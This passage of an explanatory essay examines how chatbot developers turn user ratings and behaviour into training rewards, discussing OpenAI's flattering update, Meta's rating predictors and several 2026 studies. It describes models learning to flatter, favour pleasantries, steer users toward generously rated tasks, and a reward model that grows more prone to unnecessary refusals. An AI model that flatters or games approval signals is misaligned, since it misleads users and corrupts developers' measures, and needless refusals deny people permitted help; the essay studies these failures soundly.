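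The ratings may have misled OpenAI in both training and testing. Before a release, it gives a new model to a small group of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between answers and how much they use it. These users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the positive signals from users. If people reward flattery, training on their approval teaches the model to flatter, and a test based on their approval will miss the problem.

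### What a late or friendly thumbs-up refers to

Nie and colleagues at Meta had much more experience with real ratings. They released eight versions of their model to the public between mid-2024 and April 2025. Their main reward came from annotators who compared pairs of answers, and they tried predictors of users' behaviour as an additional signal. In a small study, the predictors of a thumbs-up and of a continued conversation mostly favoured the same versions as the main reward model. Yet they concluded that such predictors were unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning.

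One reason is that people often ignore a clarifying question and press thumbs-up only when the final answer arrives, so the predictor scores long answers above questions. Suppose that a long, immediate answer gets a thumbs-up 5 per cent of the time. A clarifying question gets one only 1 per cent of the time, but the better answer that follows gets one 12 per cent of the time. Asking first yields 13 thumbs-up per hundred conversations instead of 5, but a predictor that scores one answer at a time still scores the immediate answer above the question. In the terms of the choice model, the grounding is wrong, because the user approved of the whole exchange and the predictor attributed that approval only to the last step.

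The same mistake explains a second bias. People tend to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when chatbots thank them and wish them a good night, so the predictor learns to associate pleasantries with a thumbs-up. Nie and colleagues connect this with OpenAI's flattery problem.

The balance of positive and negative ratings also differs between tasks, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A model that predicts ratings can therefore do well by recognising the task, without learning much about the quality of the answer. When the chatbot's candidate answers all concern the same task, the task affects each predicted rating equally and doesn't change the answers' ranking. But a chatbot that could change the subject might gain approval by steering people towards tasks they rate generously. An engineer who treated a rating as a choice would need a different standard for each task,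 because people expect different things from role-play and images.

Finally, the predictors relied too much on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation. Her mood may affect what she expects next, or she may be rating the whole conversation so far.

Meta kept the predictors for thumbs-up and continued conversation, but used them only to help rank candidate answers. This limits how far the chatbot can exploit the predictors' mistakes in one round of training. Suppose one answer in a thousand flatters the user, and the predictor always scores flattery highest. If the chatbot learns in each round to exactly imitate the highest-scoring of ten candidates, about 1 per cent of its answers are flattering after one round, 10 per cent after two and 63 per cent after three. Ranking therefore only delays the problem. Meta's risk is smaller than in this example because approval is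 one of several scores.

The researchers also watch for new versions that their reward models rate too highly. The twelfth version beat its predecessor 70.7 per cent of the time according to a reward model trained on user conversations, but in a test with real users the depth of engagement fell by 2.9 per cent. They now aim for a win rate of about 60 per cent. Engagement is a commercial measure, and a longer conversation isn't necessarily a better one, as the mall robot's goodbyes suggest.

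### Who rates, and what silence means

Suppose that a chatbot satisfies 80 per cent of its users. Satisfied users press thumbs-up 1 per cent of the time, and dissatisfied users press thumbs-down 10 per cent of the time. The share of positive ratings is then

(0.8 × 0.01) / (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.10) ≈ 29 per cent

so a good product looks terrible. Silence, meanwhile, means almost nothing. If a user doesn't respond, the probability that she is satisfied rises only from 80 to 81 per cent. For a reward-focused dog trainer, silence was strong evidence of a mistake, but that trainer usually responded to correct actions.

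The developer can't work out what share of users are satisfied from the ratings alone. In this example, 0.8 per cent of conversations end in a thumbs-up and 2 per cent in a thumbs-down. A chatbot that satisfies half its users would produce the same numbers if satisfied users responded 1.6 per cent of the time and dissatisfied users 4 per cent. A robot that doesn't know what its owner expected has the same difficulty.

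In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) tested a correction that groups conversations by topic, estimates how often people respond in each group, and weights each group by its actual share of conversations. They simulated biased users on a public dataset and treated GPT-4's scores as the truth. The plain average of the ratings was wrong by 25 to 43 percentage points. With rough outside knowledge of how often people give thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the correction reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points. Without that knowledge, the error was 22 to 33 points. The correction therefore helped mainly because the researchers added an assumption about who responds.

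Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, apply a similar idea to individual answers. Their method, ImplicitRM, learns from actions such as copying an answer. It assumes that a user copies only if she likes the answer (probability p) and is also inclined to act (probability t). If she doesn't copy it, the probability that she liked it is

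p(1 − t) / (1 − pt)

Suppose that p is 0.7. For a factual question, where people often copy what they need, t might be 0.6, and a missing copy lowers the probability that she liked the answer from 70 to 48 per cent. In casual conversation t might be 0.02, and the probability stays at about 70 per cent. ImplicitRM can therefore interpret a missing copy differently in each situation, while a predictor that counts every missing copy as a failure would wrongly predict that people dislike casual conversation.

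Separating p from t is difficult because the data show only how often people copy, which is p × t. A p of 0.7 and a t of 0.6 fit exactly as well as a p of 0.6 and a t of 0.7. The proof that ImplicitRM is unbiased assumes that the method has already estimated the hidden groups correctly. ImplicitRM performed well in experiments, but the researchers simulated the users' actions from datasets with explicit ratings.

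### Interpreting the signal first

People often say what was wrong with an answer in their next message. *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used follow-up messages from WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots. In a sample of 10,000, 82 per cent of follow-up messages expressed no clear opinion of the previous answer, 17 per cent were negative and 1 per cent were positive. If the researchers had treated the absence of praise as disapproval, they would have mislabelled most of the conversations.

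Instead, a language model sorted the messages into five levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction. It also looked for signs of unstated approval, such as a relevant follow-up question. The researchers discarded the messages that remained unclear and trained a reward model, WildReward, on the other 186,000 examples. For each level, WildReward estimates the probability that an answer deserves a higher one, much like the threshold model of ratings.

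The table compares its larger version (8 billion parameters) with the best of eight conventional reward models on each test. All scores are percentages.

| Test | WildReward | Best conventional model |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Hard (resisting a misleading style) | 69.7 | 62.8 |
| PPE Correctness (factual accuracy) | 65.6 | 64.4 |
| PPE Human (people's preferences) | 62.5 | 64.6 |
| JudgeBench | 66.0 | 70.2 |
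| RewardBench | 86.0 | 95.1 |

WildReward was unusually good at ignoring style, perhaps because users complain when a polished answer turns out to be wrong. It did less well on several other tests, including the one based on people's preferences. But it needed no comparisons from paid annotators, and some of its competitors were almost nine times as large. With the same amount of data, it learned more when the data came from many users than from a few.

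Users sometimes complained when a chatbot had rightly refused a dangerous request, and Peng and colleagues corrected just 572 such labels. The correction raised how often the smaller version of WildReward ranked a proper refusal above a dangerous answer from 28.5 to 90.4 per cent. However, the model's score for ranking a helpful answer to a harmless request above an unnecessary refusal fell from 97 to 72 per cent.

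These complaints probably reflected what the users wanted accurately. Peng and colleagues overruled them because a chatbot has to respect limits that some of its users reject. Inferring the user's goal more accurately wouldn't have solved this problem, since the developer first has to decide whose goal counts.

Behaviour can be even more ambiguous than words. Search engines now often show an AI-generated summary above their ordinary results. If a user then spends a long time on a linked page, the summary may have failed to answer her question, or it may have made her curious. In *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) built STaRS, a system that has a language model interpret each action in context before it estimates the user's satisfaction.

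The researchers tested STaRS on logs from a commercial search engine, in which users had rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Its estimates correlated with the ratings at 0.46, compared with 0.41 for the best alternative, and its average error was 1.08 points, compared with 1.23. Interpretation helped, but most of the variation in satisfaction remained unexplained. The users who answered the questionnaire may also have differed from those who ignored it. STaRS only estimates satisfaction, and the researchers didn't use it to train the summaries.

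Both systems rely on a language model to decide what people meant, and the model may miss information that only the user had. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) found that models resolved 9 to 32 per cent more cases when they had users' feedback. But language models used as judges often failed to detect these improvements, especially in cases that a model couldn't improve without help. A developer who relied on such judges might conclude that the feedback was useless.

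### Thumbs or finer grades

A five-point scale can produce a worse ranking than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, even though it seems to offer more information. Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025) proved this in *When Less Is More* for comparisons, in which people say which of two items they prefer and by how much. The researchers add up the answers and rank the item with the higher total first. With enough comparisons, this method makes fewer mistakes if it ignores how strong each preference was.

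Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer answer A to answer B, and each person is equally likely to call their preference mild (1 point) or strong (4 points). With 100 people, counting votes picks the wrong answer about 2 per cent of the time, while adding up the points does so about 4 per cent of the time, because a few strong opinions can outweigh many mild ones.

The result depends on Xu and colleagues' strong assumption that the difference in quality between two items affects which one a person prefers, but not how strongly she says she prefers it. Under this assumption, the stated strength of a preference is pure noise, so ignoring it helps. If people who preferred A felt strongly and those who preferred B hardly cared, stated strength would be informative.

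Real data give some support to both sides. When Xu and colleagues compared films using ratings from the website MovieLens, the simple count predicted other people's preferences better than the differences in ratings did. But the robot in Yu and colleagues' study learned better from filtered scores out of ten than from good-or-bad ratings. Neither result settles the question for chatbots, where users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to one answer instead of comparing two.

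### Raters as choosers

Meta already treats its paid annotators as people choosing between options. Its main reward model applies the Boltzmann rule to their comparisons, in which they see both options and are asked for an answer. For users' thumbs ratings, Meta predicts whether a user will press the button. Nie and colleagues don't describe any model of what the user expected or why she responded at all. OpenAI doesn't explain how it turned thumbs ratings into a reward.

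No deployed chatbot is publicly known to interpret thumbs ratings as choices in Jeon and colleagues' sense. No one appears to have tested with real users whether this would make a chatbot more helpful or less likely to flatter.
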